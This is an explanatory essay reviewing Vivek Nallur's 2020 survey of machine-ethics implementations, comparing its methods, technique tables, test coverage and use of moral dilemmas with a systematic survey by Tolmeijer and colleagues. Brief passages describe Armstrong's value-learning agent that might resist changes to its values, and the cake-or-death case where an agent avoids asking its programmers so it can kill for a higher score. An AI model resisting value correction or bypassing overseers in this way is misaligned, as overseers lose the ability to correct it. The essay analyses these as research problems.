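# Vivek Nallur's "Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics" (2020)

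## What did the survey set out to do, and how was it made?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines choose and act ethically. Its researchers come mostly from computer science and moral philosophy. They study what a care-home robot should do once it is at work, for example, rather than whether the home's managers should buy it, which belongs to the ethics of the people who build or use machines. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed the field's implementations, meaning the working programs, robots and formal models in which researchers have encoded some ethical rule, value or theory. He wanted to know which theories they were encoding, which techniques they used, and how anyone could check the result, and he found no agreement on any of these questions.

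Researchers are still working on how to implement ethical reasoning in AI systems. Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*, reports on a workshop on the subject in Manchester in November 2026. Its programme chair, Louise Dennis, who led one of the projects in Nallur's survey, thought that only five people had come to the first workshop.

### Machine ethics and its basic terms

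An example from elder care shows the kind of decision at issue. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a robot that reminds a resident to take her medicine. She snoozes the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. It can immediately report this to a care worker off site, which protects her health but somewhat reduces her autonomy. It can log the incident and reset its timer, which leaves the choice with her but may leave her worse off. Or it can remind her again, which serves both her health and her autonomy for a while, but if it only repeats the reminder, the result is eventually the same as if it had only logged the incident.

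Many papers in the field use some version of this case. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two of the field's early researchers, programmed a robot to handle it. According to UConn Today, a computer discovered the ethical principle that determines how often the robot reminds people and when it notifies an overseer such as a doctor.

Moral philosophers could approach the robot's choice in at least three ways. Consequentialism judges an act by its outcomes, so it would matter greatly whether the resident had skipped a vitamin or a heart drug. Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it keeps or breaks duties. A robot built on this theory would check each option against duties such as obeying the resident and reporting missed doses, and would need some way to rank those duties when they conflict. Virtue ethics judges an act by the character it expresses, so the question becomes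 what a kind and respectful carer would do.

These labels can be hard to apply to software. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that a system that follows rules because they maximise well-being in the long run can look very similar to one that follows the same rules as duties. Either system could have the rule "Report every missed dose". To tell which theory a program implements, a reader often needs to know why its designers chose the rule, which may not be clear from the code.

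Researchers also disagree about whether a machine that makes such choices is a moral agent. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the philosopher James Moor's widely cited scheme of four levels. An assembly-line robot has an ethical impact because it takes over somebody's job. An autopilot is an implicit ethical agent because its designers built safety into it, but it contains no ethical premises. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning in its decisions, as the medicine robot does if it weighs the resident's health against her autonomy. A full ethical agent can make explicit judgements and justify them, and only humans currently qualify.

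Müller (2025), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that the field has a consistent subject. On weak readings, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting or even acting, which people would not normally call having an ethics. On strong readings, machine ethics is about artificial moral agents, machines that make their own moral decisions, and there may be none. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the term "artificial moral agents" and write of "ethical machines" instead. Nallur does not take up the question, and I think his project doesn't need an answer, because a missed dose matters to the resident whether or not philosophers decide that the robot has an ethics.

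### Nallur's case for the subject

Nallur, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, came to machine ethics from another area of computer science. In UCD's *Staff Research Interests* he writes that he has "recently started work on Machine Ethics", and that his preferred tool is multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact. Among the questions he lists there are what kinds of ethics autonomous machines would agree on among themselves, and how anyone could ensure that individually ethical machines do not combine to produce unethical behaviour. He gave a talk called "Machine Ethics Landscape" in Helsinki in March 2019. The peer-reviewed journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published the article online on 8 July 2020, in volume 26, issue 5, pages 2381 to 2399. Nallur posted a preprint on arXiv on 1 September.

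Nallur's argument starts from autonomy, which he defines as "effective decision-making power over goals, that influences some action in the real-world". His first example is traffic lights that change their own timings as traffic thickens, and he adds transport systems that set ticket prices by demand, cameras that decide which people to track, and hospital machines that recommend a treatment. None of them needs consciousness or a view about right and wrong. Because the definition is so broad, he can say that autonomous machines already affect people's lives, and he concludes that they need a sense of ethics that reflects the society around them.

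The survey reaches that conclusion quickly. Müller sees a "dubious inference" in some of the field's writing, from the premise that machines act in ethically relevant ways to the conclusion that we need a machine ethics. If the ticket-pricing system charges stranded passengers ten times the normal fare during a flood, for example, the transport authority can cap fares without anyone having to build fairness into the software.

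Nallur's argument relies more on two further premises. The first is that designers find they cannot foresee every situation their systems will meet, and that the results can be entirely unpredictable when those systems interact with people, animals or other machines. An authority can cap the fares in advance only if somebody has foreseen the flood. He therefore wants basic guarantees about how such machines behave. Second, he expects people to trust a machine more readily if they know that moral principles guide and constrain it. This is a claim about public attitudes and leaves open whether the machine deserves the trust.

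The limits of foresight also make Nallur's own project harder, because designers cannot write rules for situations they cannot foresee. He uses this point later in the article against systems that work from fixed rules. What he calls an "ethically complete" agent could deal ethically with all situations, including those its designer never anticipated, and he expects rule-based agents to struggle with anything new.

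People currently insist that a human make the final decision when a machine's choices could gravely affect lives. Nallur's other premise is that this kind of oversight is unlikely to scale as systems from several domains interact at different speeds. He imagines emergency vehicles that choose the best hospital and route. After a large accident, requiring a person to approve each choice could slow the rescue. Yet some of the choices are plainly moral ones, such as whether to give priority to a wounded adult with a better chance of recovery or to make sure that someone attends to the children first, whatever their condition.

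Some researchers cited by Tolmeijer and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from hard cases like this, and would not let machines act autonomously where people disagree about the most ethical course. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that deciding not to act also has a moral side, and that such a ban gives up the machines' benefits. Autonomous cars, for instance, could prevent many traffic accidents. A middle course is for the machine to advise and a person to decide. MedEthEx, one of the earliest systems Nallur discusses, worked this way. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change his mind, but the nurse could ignore the advice.

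Nallur's point about scale is strong when time is short, as with ambulances after a train crash. It is much weaker for the medicine robot, which can usually wait for a care worker.

### How he chose the systems

Nallur's abstract emphasizes the breadth of both ethical theories and techniques, but the article gives far more space to the techniques. His reason is that computer scientists and roboticists care about validation, so they have discussed how to evaluate implementations more than which theory is the better candidate.

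Nallur does not say how he picked the systems. He gives no search terms or databases, no criteria for including or excluding papers, and no count of the papers he read and rejected. He accurately describes his coverage as partial, saying that he considers "software implementation techniques used by some researchers in various domains". His first table sorts 11 works by technique and domain, and his second compares 10 works on seven points. Eight works are in both tables, so the tables cover 13 in total. He introduces the second table as a comparison of the implementations he has already discussed, but it omits three works from the first, including Ronald Arkin's design for armed robots that obey the laws of war, and he does not explain why. MedEthEx appears in the text but in neither table.

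Not every team had opened its code to outside scrutiny, and Nallur says he inferred the mechanisms behind some of the implementations. He could not always tell whether a system represents actions separately from ethics. He is the sole author and mentions no second reader who checked how he sorted the systems.

Tolmeijer and her four co-authors at the University of Zürich, a group of ethicists and computer scientists, conducted their survey of the same year differently. They searched eight named databases for papers that combined the word "implementation" with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "roboethics". The searches returned 706 results, including duplicates across databases. Of these, 37 met the group's written criteria. A paper had to implement a system, or describe one in enough detail for others to implement it, and its main focus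 had to be ethical behaviour. They excluded purely theoretical work. The group then followed up related work, and other work by the same first authors, until no new paper qualified, which brought the total to 49.

They classified each paper by ethical theory, by nontechnical aspects such as how its authors evaluated the system, and by technical aspects such as the type of technology. Nallur's tables have no column for ethical theory. Because the theory classification was most likely to be disputed, two philosophers and a computer scientist judged it separately and then argued over their differences. They never agreed on four papers, which they labelled "ambiguous". Finally, the group sent a draft to 45 authors of the systems. Eighteen replied, and twelve proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. The group altered six entries across four papers.

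Even a classification that several specialists had argued over needed some correction from the people who built the systems. Nallur reports no comparable check, so any single cell in his tables is best treated as one informed person's interpretation of a paper.

The difference matters most for claims about how common something is. Tolmeijer and colleagues can say that about half of their papers draw on a single type of ethical theory, and that only about a tenth rely purely on machine learning. In Nallur's first table, one of the eleven works uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. That share, 9 percent, is close to the other survey's tenth, but the match means little because readers can't tell how Nallur chose the eleven works. He also writes that the attempts he describes are concentrated in very few domains, and that the trolley problem, in which a driver must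 choose who dies, is the dilemma researchers use most in their evaluations. Both claims may well be true of the whole field, but he gives no count for either.

A hand-picked set of systems can still show that somebody has built a certain kind of machine, and how it works. It can also show disagreement. If a dozen serious projects rest on rival theories and techniques, the field has no consensus, and a longer list would not create one. It is weaker evidence that something does not exist. When Nallur writes that there are no generally accepted test cases, a reader would like to know where he looked. The systematic survey supports his claim, since Tolmeijer and colleagues also found no benchmarks, the shared test cases that would let researchers compare systems.

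His selection does not look eccentric beside theirs, either. Six of his 13 works are on their list, and another five have lead authors who appear there with a different paper. Only two have no counterpart: Alan Mackworth's chapter on robot architectures, and a paper by Serramia and colleagues on choosing norms, the rules that permit, require or forbid actions for agents in a group. But more than thirty of the 49 papers on their list have lead authors with no work in Nallur's tables.

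The systematic survey acknowledges several limits. It covered only theories explicitly programmed into a machine, and kept one paper per author where several described similar systems. It may have missed important papers, and having so few assessors may have introduced some bias. The search terms also favour researchers who use the field's own vocabulary. The search and the follow-up could both easily have missed an engineer who built a robot to respect patients' wishes but never called it machine ethics. The "about half" figure therefore applies only to papers presented as machine ethics, and with 49 papers, each one changes it by about two percentage points.

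A survey of 48 machines also has little room to discuss each one. Nallur spends more than a page on one humanoid robot that Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed, and follows its decisions layer by layer. This lets him show exactly where the robot is fragile. Its priorities depend on hand-coded numbers, and a typo that still leaves the code valid could reverse them.

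## How does the survey sort the systems by technique, domain and ethical theory?

Nallur's first table has a row for each of six techniques and a column for each of three domains: robots and robot simulations, uncrewed vehicles and other cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment), and software on its own. The version below replaces his citations with short descriptions.

| Technique | Robots and robot simulations | Uncrewed vehicles and cyber-physical systems | Software only |
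| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | Bringsjord's logic-based governor; the Asimov robot | Dennis's aircraft planner | |
| Constraint satisfaction | Arkin's armed robots; Mackworth's robot architecture | | Cointe's judging agents |
| Reinforcement learning | | | Abel's learning agent |
| Causal networks | HERA | | |
| Normative agents | | | Serramia's norm selection; Cointe's judging agents; Armstrong's value-learning agent |
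| Hybrid | GenEth | | |

Only 8 of the 18 cells have an entry, and the vehicle column has one. The ten empty cells are weak evidence of gaps in the field, since *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a later systematic review, describes the survey as a qualitative analysis of selected prominent works. Tolmeijer and colleagues also list a system that could fill the empty vehicle cell under constraint satisfaction, in which Thornton and colleagues set constraints and costs for an automated car.

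### How the techniques work

An ethical governor is a module that checks a machine's planned actions and blocks those that break set rules. Bringsjord and colleagues built an early one in formal logic. Nallur reports that they had trouble with speed and contradictions, only the first of which faster computers can fix. Suppose a care robot must obey the resident and report every missed dose, and the resident tells it not to report one. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that accepts both rules could prove that it must report the dose and that it must not. Even simple contradictions like this make it hard to guarantee how the machine will behave.

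A constraint describes something that must never happen, whereas a rule usually states which actions a machine may take and when. If the software can show that an action satisfies the constraint, it is mathematically certain that the machine will not reach the forbidden state. The machine can also report which constraint stopped it. Arkin's design for armed robots takes its constraints from the laws of war. It has a governor that suppresses unlawful lethal action, a control that keeps plans within the rules, and an adaptor that, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues, can tighten the constraints.

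Nallur objects that some of the most important laws of war are very hard to turn into constraints. A ban on firing within 500 metres of a hospital is easy to write down, but a ban on civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain requires judging how much each is worth, and he says no known governor could do that. Arkin's architecture does not specify how the robot should decide whether an act is permissible. The mathematical certainty also covers only what the robot has represented correctly. If it misidentifies an ambulance as an army truck, an attack could satisfy every constraint and still be a war crime.

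The table has no row for model checking, although Nallur discusses it alongside the other techniques. Model checking is a mathematical method that explores every state of a model to see whether a stated property always holds. Dennis and colleagues applied it to an uncrewed aircraft whose planner ranks ethical concerns. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the order, from most to least serious, as harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to other property. If the engine failed and the aircraft could come down only on a busy road, a field of cattle or an empty greenhouse, the planner should choose the greenhouse. The model checker confirms that the planner never picks a plan with a more serious breach when one with a milder breach is available.

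Verifying four properties of the aircraft took four days. Nallur objects that the method assumes one foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The objection about a single plan is hard to reconcile with his second table, where the planner compares conflicting plans and chooses the least unethical. His objection about context is stronger, because engineers can wait four days before a flight but cannot repeat the check in the air when the aircraft's task or surroundings change. He classifies the system under rules, which is reasonable because the aircraft follows ranked rules and the engineers use model checking to check whether it follows them correctly.

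Abel and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning to teach a machine the ethical response through rewards. They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a partly random world that the agent can only partly observe. The agent has to learn the ethical principle, which is represented as a hidden utility function that scores outcomes.

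This means the designer doesn't have to commit to a definite ethical position at the start, but Nallur points out that they must still build the utility function and make sure the agent can learn it from what it observes. A medicine robot that can detect an open pillbox, but not whether the resident has swallowed the pill, might only learn to get the box opened. Nallur adds that computing the correct behaviour can be impossible even when the agent partly foresees the future, which greatly limits how complex the agent's situations can be.

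HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a project by Lindner and colleagues. A designer draws each action and its consequences as a graph, with arrows that run from causes to effects and never loop back. The designer also writes each ethical principle as a logical formula, and a model checker checks whether the principle permits the action. Because the graph and the principles are separate, the designer can use the same graph with several ethical theories. Nallur considers this approach much more flexible than the other attempts.

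Nallur notes as a weakness that a person has to build HERA's graphs in advance and the agent cannot revise them in light of new information. How the designer draws a graph can determine whether HERA permits an action. One of HERA's principles is double effect, which permits some harm as a side effect of doing good but forbids harm as the means. Suppose the medicine robot reports a missed dose, a carer visits, and the resident takes the pill but loses some of her freedom to choose. The principle can permit the report if the designer draws her loss of freedom as a side effect of the visit, but forbids the report if the designer draws that loss as the step that gets the pill taken.

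Berreby and colleagues' agents also reason about causes. They use event calculus, a logic for events and their effects, to work out whether an action caused a harm and what would have happened without it. Nallur describes this system and includes it in his second table but not the first.

Other researchers start from norms, the rules for agents in a group. Serramia and colleagues treat the choice of norms as an optimisation problem. Their program encodes which norms exclude each other, which can substitute for each other and which are more general versions of others. It searches for the smallest set of norms that has no conflicts or redundancy and supports all the listed moral values.

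A care home, for example, might list health and autonomy as its values and consider three norms:

- Report every missed dose (supports health).
- Report every missed dose of heart medicine (supports health).
- Ask the resident before reporting a missed vitamin (supports autonomy).

The general reporting norm conflicts with the vitamin norm and makes the heart-medicine norm redundant. The program would therefore choose the heart-medicine norm and the vitamin norm, which together support both values. Nallur does not name a weakness specific to this method. He worries about norms in general, because it is hard to get many agents to agree on even one, and nobody has settled which norm should take priority when they disagree. The method also depends on whoever lists the values. If the care home forgot to list autonomy, the program would have no reason to keep the vitamin norm.

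The same row contains two different kinds of system. Cointe and colleagues built agents that represent what is good and what is right, and use these representations to judge their own and other agents' behaviour. Nallur also lists this work under constraint satisfaction, because the agents check whether actions violate any constraints. Armstrong considers an agent that learns its values while it operates, and might resist changes to them or encourage bad changes. He proposes an additional utility function to govern how the agent's values change, so that it gains nothing by doing either. Nallur's description of this work doesn't mention choosing norms, so the row might be better named "norms and values".

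The Andersons' GenEth is the only entry in the hybrid row. Ethicists give the program cases they have already judged, and it records how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties. It then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit examples, to find a principle behind the ethicists' answers. A robot applies this principle to rank its possible actions from most to least ethically preferable, including in situations unlike the training cases.

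Nallur describes GenEth as a healthcare robot, but Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it as a general analyser of moral dilemmas that the Andersons also applied to elder care. Nallur is more positive about this line of work than about most others. It moved from software to simulated robots and then to real ones, and he thinks this progression could help remove ethical "bugs" before deployment. The only limit he notes is that GenEth does not keep learning. The approach also works best where ethicists already agree, since they supply the answers.

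### The robot that follows Asimov's Laws

The system that Nallur explains at greatest length follows the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) uses the laws to demonstrate a method and gives them no special status.

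The robot's ordinary controller has three layers. One sets goals such as delivering a package, another turns goals into tasks such as picking up an object, and the last turns tasks into movements. Vanderelst and Winfield added a fourth layer, which Nallur calls a consequence engine. It simulates what each possible action would do to the robot and to people nearby, scores the results, and can override the controller. In his account, the engine gives a large penalty to any outcome that breaks a law, largest for the First Law and smallest for the Third.

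He gives no figures, so this example uses illustrative penalties of −100 for injuring a person, −10 for disobeying an order, which breaks the Second Law, and −1 for damage to the robot. If a resident orders the robot to push her wheelchair down a steep ramp and the simulation predicts that the chair will tip over and injure her, the robot refuses, because obeying would score −100 and refusing −10. If she orders it to cross a wet floor that may damage its motors, it obeys, because obeying scores −1 and refusing −10.

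If a programmer leaves out one minus sign, the First Law penalty becomes +100 and the code still runs. Pushing the wheelchair down the ramp now scores +100 and refusing still scores −10, so the robot pushes it. Even without an order, it would look for ways to injure people, because nothing else scores as highly. Nallur warns of this fragility, and the robot's designers, Vanderelst and Winfield, demonstrated it in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), where changing a single line of code turned a helpful robot into a competitive or aggressive one.

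A missing minus sign would probably show up in the first trial, but a First Law penalty mistyped as −1 instead of −100 could go unnoticed for much longer, because the robot would behave well until an order conflicted with somebody's safety.

The original design does not use three graded penalties. In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the human, and one of two locations in a small arena was dangerous. About once a second, the ethical layer compared up to five places the robot could go. For each, it predicted the human's final distance *d* from the danger, in metres, and turned this into a safety score:

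safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the danger, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the score is above 0.75, at a distance of more than about 36 centimetres, the robot ranks the option by its own safety and by whether it is obeying an order. Otherwise it ranks the option by the human's safety alone. As in the wheelchair example, the robot could disobey to prevent harm. In one experiment it left the route it had been ordered to follow, blocked the human's way to the danger, and then carried out the order.

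However, this scoring does not always give the First Law priority. Under the published formula, an option that leaves the human 33 centimetres from the danger scores about 0.69, while an option that keeps the human well clear but disobeys an order can score at most 0.25. The robot would therefore obey the order and leave the human at risk. None of the four experiments tested this case.

Nallur also writes that the consequence engine rules out actions rather than choosing them, but in the original paper it does both. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the engine makes the robot take it, which is why the robot steps into the human's path. A robot that could only reject its own plans would struggle to obey the First Law's ban on harm through inaction.

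### Which ethical theories the survey covers

Nallur mentions ethical theories mostly in passing. His consequentialist example is Asimov's Laws. His deontological examples are W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them, and a care robot by Shim and Arkin. HERA is his example of a system that incorporates several theories. He recommends none of these theories. Because philosophers disagree, he points to William MacAskill's proposal to treat the choice as a vote that weights each theory by the user's credence, or degree of confidence, in it, from 0 to 1. A user with a credence of 0.7 in a consequentialist theory and 0.3 in a deontological one would give the consequentialist theory more weight but still take the deontological one into account.

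The survey does not cover virtue ethics. This partly reflects what researchers had built, since Tolmeijer and colleagues found no system based purely on it. They did find a few that combined it with other theories, including Thornton's automated car. In Thornton's design, virtue ethics gives different vehicles different goals, so an ambulance is penalized less than a taxi for breaking a traffic rule.

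Tolmeijer and colleagues do sort systems by theory. The table below gives their labels for seven of the systems that appear in both surveys. "Configurable" means that whoever uses the system chooses the theory.

| System | Row in Nallur's first table | Theory according to Tolmeijer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov robot | Rule-based | Consequentialist |
| Dennis's aircraft planner | Rule-based | Deontological |
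| Cointe's judging agents | Constraint satisfaction; normative agents | Configurable |
| Abel's learning agent | Reinforcement learning | Consequentialist |
| HERA | Causal networks | Hybrid (a mixture of theories) |
| Armstrong's value-learning agent | Normative agents | Consequentialist |
| Shim and Arkin's care robot | Not included | Deontological |

Systems that use the same technique can use different ethical theories. The rule-based row contains both a consequentialist and a deontological system, even though "rule-based" sounds deontological.

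The word "hybrid" can also mislead. In Nallur's table it means a mixture of techniques, so it applies to GenEth. In HERA's name it means a mixture of ethical principles, and Nallur lists HERA under causal networks. Mixing theories raises a problem that mixing techniques does not, because theories can disagree about the same act. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify HERA as having no specified order of priority among its principles. If a consequentialist calculation permits a report and double effect forbids it, somebody still has to decide which to follow.

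Nallur calls Asimov's Laws "the most straightforward consequential framework", but on their own they look more like duties. They require a robot to avoid injuring people, to obey and to protect itself, and none requires it to maximize well-being. A consequentialist could approve of injuring one person to save five, but the First Law forbids injuring anyone. It also forbids letting the five come to harm through inaction, so the robot would break the law either way.

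Designers have to decide what happens in such cases, and the Asimov robots' designers did so by comparing harms. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an earlier robot that normally avoided colliding with people but could hit someone to stop them falling into a hole. A strict duty to avoid collisions would have ruled this out.

In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) say they aim to implement consequentialist ethics, but they require only that a designer can compute how desirable an action is from its predicted outcome. They say it is trivial to restate the Andersons' rule about patients who refuse medicine so that the robot keeps reminding the patient as long as the predicted benefit or harm is above a threshold. The original rule came from a principle of respect for the patient's autonomy. If designers can translate duties into scores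 this easily, the label "consequentialist" describes how the robot applies its rules and reveals little about what they require.

The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), took a similarly limited view. She said that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, but that this falls well short of showing it can choose the right action all things considered.

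Nallur's label therefore fits the robot better than it fits the laws. Under the illustrative penalties, disobeying eleven orders would score −110 and one injury would score −100, so a robot that added up its penalties would let somebody get hurt in order to obey the eleven orders. Asimov's Laws do not allow this, because no number of orders can outweigh the First Law.

The rule-based row is also an odd place for this robot. Vanderelst and Winfield present simulation as an addition to logic-based systems such as Bringsjord's, but Nallur puts their robot and Bringsjord's system in the same cell. The row would better suit the robot in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), whose governor stores Asimov's Laws as explicit rules and uses them to rank tasks after a simulator has predicted their outcomes.

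Shim and Arkin's robot is also hard to label. It assists carers of people with Parkinson's disease and steps in when either the carer or the patient breaks a rule, for instance by yelling. Nallur writes in the text that it uses deontological ethics, but in his second table he writes "No particular theory is implemented". Both descriptions are defensible. The rules consist of obligations and prohibitions, as a deontologist's would, but the designers took them from medical literature and expert advice rather than from a moral theory.

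## What did the survey find about how the systems were tested?

Of the ten systems in Nallur's second table, three had a user study and five had simulations, including two that had both. The other four had neither. Nallur compares the systems on seven points instead of ranking them by score because there are no accepted test cases.

### The seven points of comparison

The list below gives each point with his explanation of it:

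- User studies: a machine's ethical effects become clear when it works among people.
- Simulations: user studies are expensive to run on a large scale, so a simulation can serve as a first check.
- Representation of actions: how the system represents what it and others do, and how it reasons about this.
- Representation of ethics: how the system represents the values or rules that it should uphold.
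- One or several agents: whether the system considers a single point of view or allows for others with different abilities and goals.
- Continuous learning: social customs change and differ between communities, so a machine with a long working life has to adapt. Few systems last long enough for this to matter yet.
- Downloadable code: people outside the team need to check the builders' claims before anyone can trust the machine.

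Nallur does not say why representation matters, but he writes elsewhere in the article that many programs build ethics directly into their decision-making, which makes it very hard for a machine to reason about its own behaviour. GenEth, for example, turns sensor readings into a list of true-or-false values and compares the list with a separate set of duties.

The table below gives his other entries. The last column comes from his appendix, which lists where readers can find the code.

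| System | User study | Simulation | Agents considered | Keeps learning | Marked as downloadable | Address in appendix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEth | Yes | Yes | Several, one at a time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asimov robot | No | Yes | One | No | Yes | Not found |
| Berreby's causal agents | No | Yes | Several | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serramia's norm selection | No | No | Several | No | No | |
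| Shim and Arkin's care robot | Yes | No | Several, one at a time | No | No | |
| HERA | Yes | Yes | One | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dennis's aircraft planner | No | No | Several | No | No | |
| Cointe's judging agents | No | No | Several | No | Yes | Not found |
| Abel's learning agent | No | Yes | One | No | Yes | Yes |
| Armstrong's value-learning agent | No | No | One | Yes | No | |

Nallur records whether each system was tested but gives little detail about the tests. For user studies, he does not say how many people took part, what they did, or how they judged the machine. He also leaves out which dilemma each team used and what the machine chose. For example, the survey shows that HERA was tested on people, but not whether it behaved well.

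Nallur marks Dennis's aircraft "no" for both kinds of test, although he writes in the text that the team tried its planner on "common-sense dilemmas". His table also has no column for model checking, which the team used. Model checking is exhaustive, while a simulation samples only some cases. Dennis's aircraft, one of the four systems that appear untested, therefore had the most thorough test of whether its planner follows its ranking of harms. The check gives no evidence about whether the ranking is right.

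The columns also fit the Asimov robot poorly. It has a "yes" under simulation, but its designers used physical robots, which made the tests more realistic than a software simulation and less realistic than a trial with people.

Armstrong's agent is the only one in the survey that keeps learning, and it had neither kind of test. Armstrong writes about the dangers of such learning, so even this one case is hardly a success for that approach.

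Nallur marks six of the ten systems as downloadable, but his appendix gives addresses for only four, so a reader who relied on his list could check the code of just those four. The entry for the other two, the Asimov robot and Cointe's agents, is "Not Found At Time of Writing".

Two systems that Nallur leaves out of the table were no better tested. MedEthEx was a proof of concept that its designers never tested with users in a real setting, and he found no experiments on how well Arkin's armed robots choose between actions.

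### The four dilemmas

According to Nallur, the most popular way to evaluate these systems is to simulate moral dilemmas. He describes four that researchers commonly use.

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley must choose between two tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one. Foot's real subject was abortion, and LaCroix (2022) explains in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that trolleys were useful to her because readers have fewer settled opinions about them.

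Nallur writes that the trolley problem is about double effect, the principle about side effects and means that HERA also uses. He describes the principle loosely, referring in one place to an unintended bad consequence and in another to regrettable means. The difference matters here because a driver who steers towards the one man does not need him to die to save the five, so his death is a side effect, which the principle can permit.

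The lying dilemma comes from Lindner and colleagues, the team behind HERA. A healthcare robot can get a patient to exercise by lying and making him feel guilty. Nallur presents this as another case of double effect, but here the lie is the means of getting the patient to exercise. If the designers count a lie as a harm, the principle forbids it no matter how much the patient's health improves.

Abel and colleagues based the burning room on an earlier dilemma by Briggs and Scheutz. A robot must decide whether to sacrifice itself to save an object that somebody values. The decision depends on how much the person values the object compared with the robot, which the robot does not know and has no time to find out. A box of old newspapers would probably not be worth losing the robot, but the only photographs of a dead husband might be.

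In Armstrong's "cake or death" problem, a robot can either bake a cake or kill someone. The choice is easy for a person, but an agent that is still learning its values can consistently get it wrong. Suppose the agent assigns a 50% chance to cakes being valuable and a 50% chance to deaths being valuable. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if cakes are valuable, or kill three people, worth 3 if deaths are. If it asks its programmers which is valuable, it expects them to answer "cakes", so the most it could score is 1. If it doesn't ask, killing has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills without asking.

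### Can a dilemma test a machine's ethics?

Nallur defends dilemmas, with reservations, as a "neutral" and "objective" test (the quotation marks are his), because researchers can put the same case to any system, whatever its technique or theory. He concedes that the four dilemmas may illustrate only one kind of problem, apply in only a few domains, and reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. Adding dilemmas from other domains would widen the coverage, but he has no similar answer to the objection that dilemmas are the wrong kind of test altogether. He expects engineers to keep using dilemmas because they feel they need benchmarks and nobody has offered another objective method.

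This is more a forecast than a justification. Nallur's table includes user studies, and he writes that nothing can replace expensive and careful experiments if people want to be sure that a robot like Vanderelst and Winfield's has moral principles. He must mean that nobody has offered a cheap alternative that every team could share.

LaCroix thinks dilemmas cannot serve this purpose. He quotes the survey's description of researchers calling an implementation successful if it can "resolve a dilemma in a particular manner", and he calls the practice a category mistake. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) quotes the same sentence as something Nallur "suggests", which is unfair to him because he was reporting what many teams do.

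ImageNet, an ordinary benchmark, contains more than 14 million labelled photographs, and researchers score a program by how often it gives the right label. Nearly 6 percent of those labels are wrong, according to *A Category Mistake* (2022), also by LaCroix, on the Blog of the APA. Even so, whether a photograph shows a dog is a matter of fact. LaCroix argues that a moral dilemma has no right answer to use as a label, because philosophers design dilemmas to be hard.

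Philosophers use moral dilemmas to compare cases. Most people think it is permissible to pull a switch that diverts a trolley from five people to one, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although each act kills one person and saves five. According to LaCroix, Foot explains this by saying that duties not to harm usually outweigh duties to help. If a person has these intuitions, the difference between the two duties explains them, but someone with other intuitions has not failed a test.

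Researchers who want a benchmark therefore have to get their answers elsewhere, often from the public. The Moral Machine Experiment, an online game, collected nearly 40 million responses about which people or animals a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Players tended to favour humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. One of the researchers behind it said its purpose was purely descriptive, but he and two others soon proposed using the responses to automate such decisions by a kind of vote. LaCroix objects that a car's score would then measure its agreement with what respondents say they prefer. The game also asked about people of higher and lower social status. If most players had chosen to save executives over homeless people, a car that always did so would have scored well.

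LaCroix considers a reply from anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral facts. If they are right, public opinion may be the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. He accepts this but calls it beside the point, because researchers often believe, and tell others, that they are measuring ethics itself. This narrows his objection considerably. It is a category mistake to advertise a car as 80 percent ethical, but not to report that it agrees with 80 percent of respondents.

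Nallur also accepts some uses of dilemmas. Philosophers can vary a case to find which feature changes people's intuitions. A proxy such as a survey can be acceptable if it represents what researchers care about and they remember what they are measuring. He adds in a footnote that if philosophers established one theory as correct, researchers could use dilemmas to validate machines against it.

A designer who claims only to have implemented a particular theory doesn't have to wait for that. If a program is supposed to minimise deaths and it steers the trolley towards the five, it has a bug. HERA's designers can run one dilemma under several principles and check that the program returns the verdict each principle implies. LaCroix's criticism doesn't rule out this use of dilemmas, because passing shows only that the program follows the theory, not that the theory is right. LaCroix makes a similar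 point about Dennis's aircraft, arguing that somebody must already know which plan is "least unethical" in order to choose it. In practice, he thinks, the phrase seems to mean the plan least unacceptable to some part of society.

Also, his objection is strong against the trolley problem and the lying robot, where thoughtful people disagree, but weaker against the other two dilemmas. Cake or death has an obvious right answer, so a robot that kills someone has failed. The burning room has a reasonable answer once the robot knows what its owner values, so the difficulty is missing information. These two cases mostly test whether a machine's reasoning breaks down, and LaCroix gives no good reason to stop using them for that.

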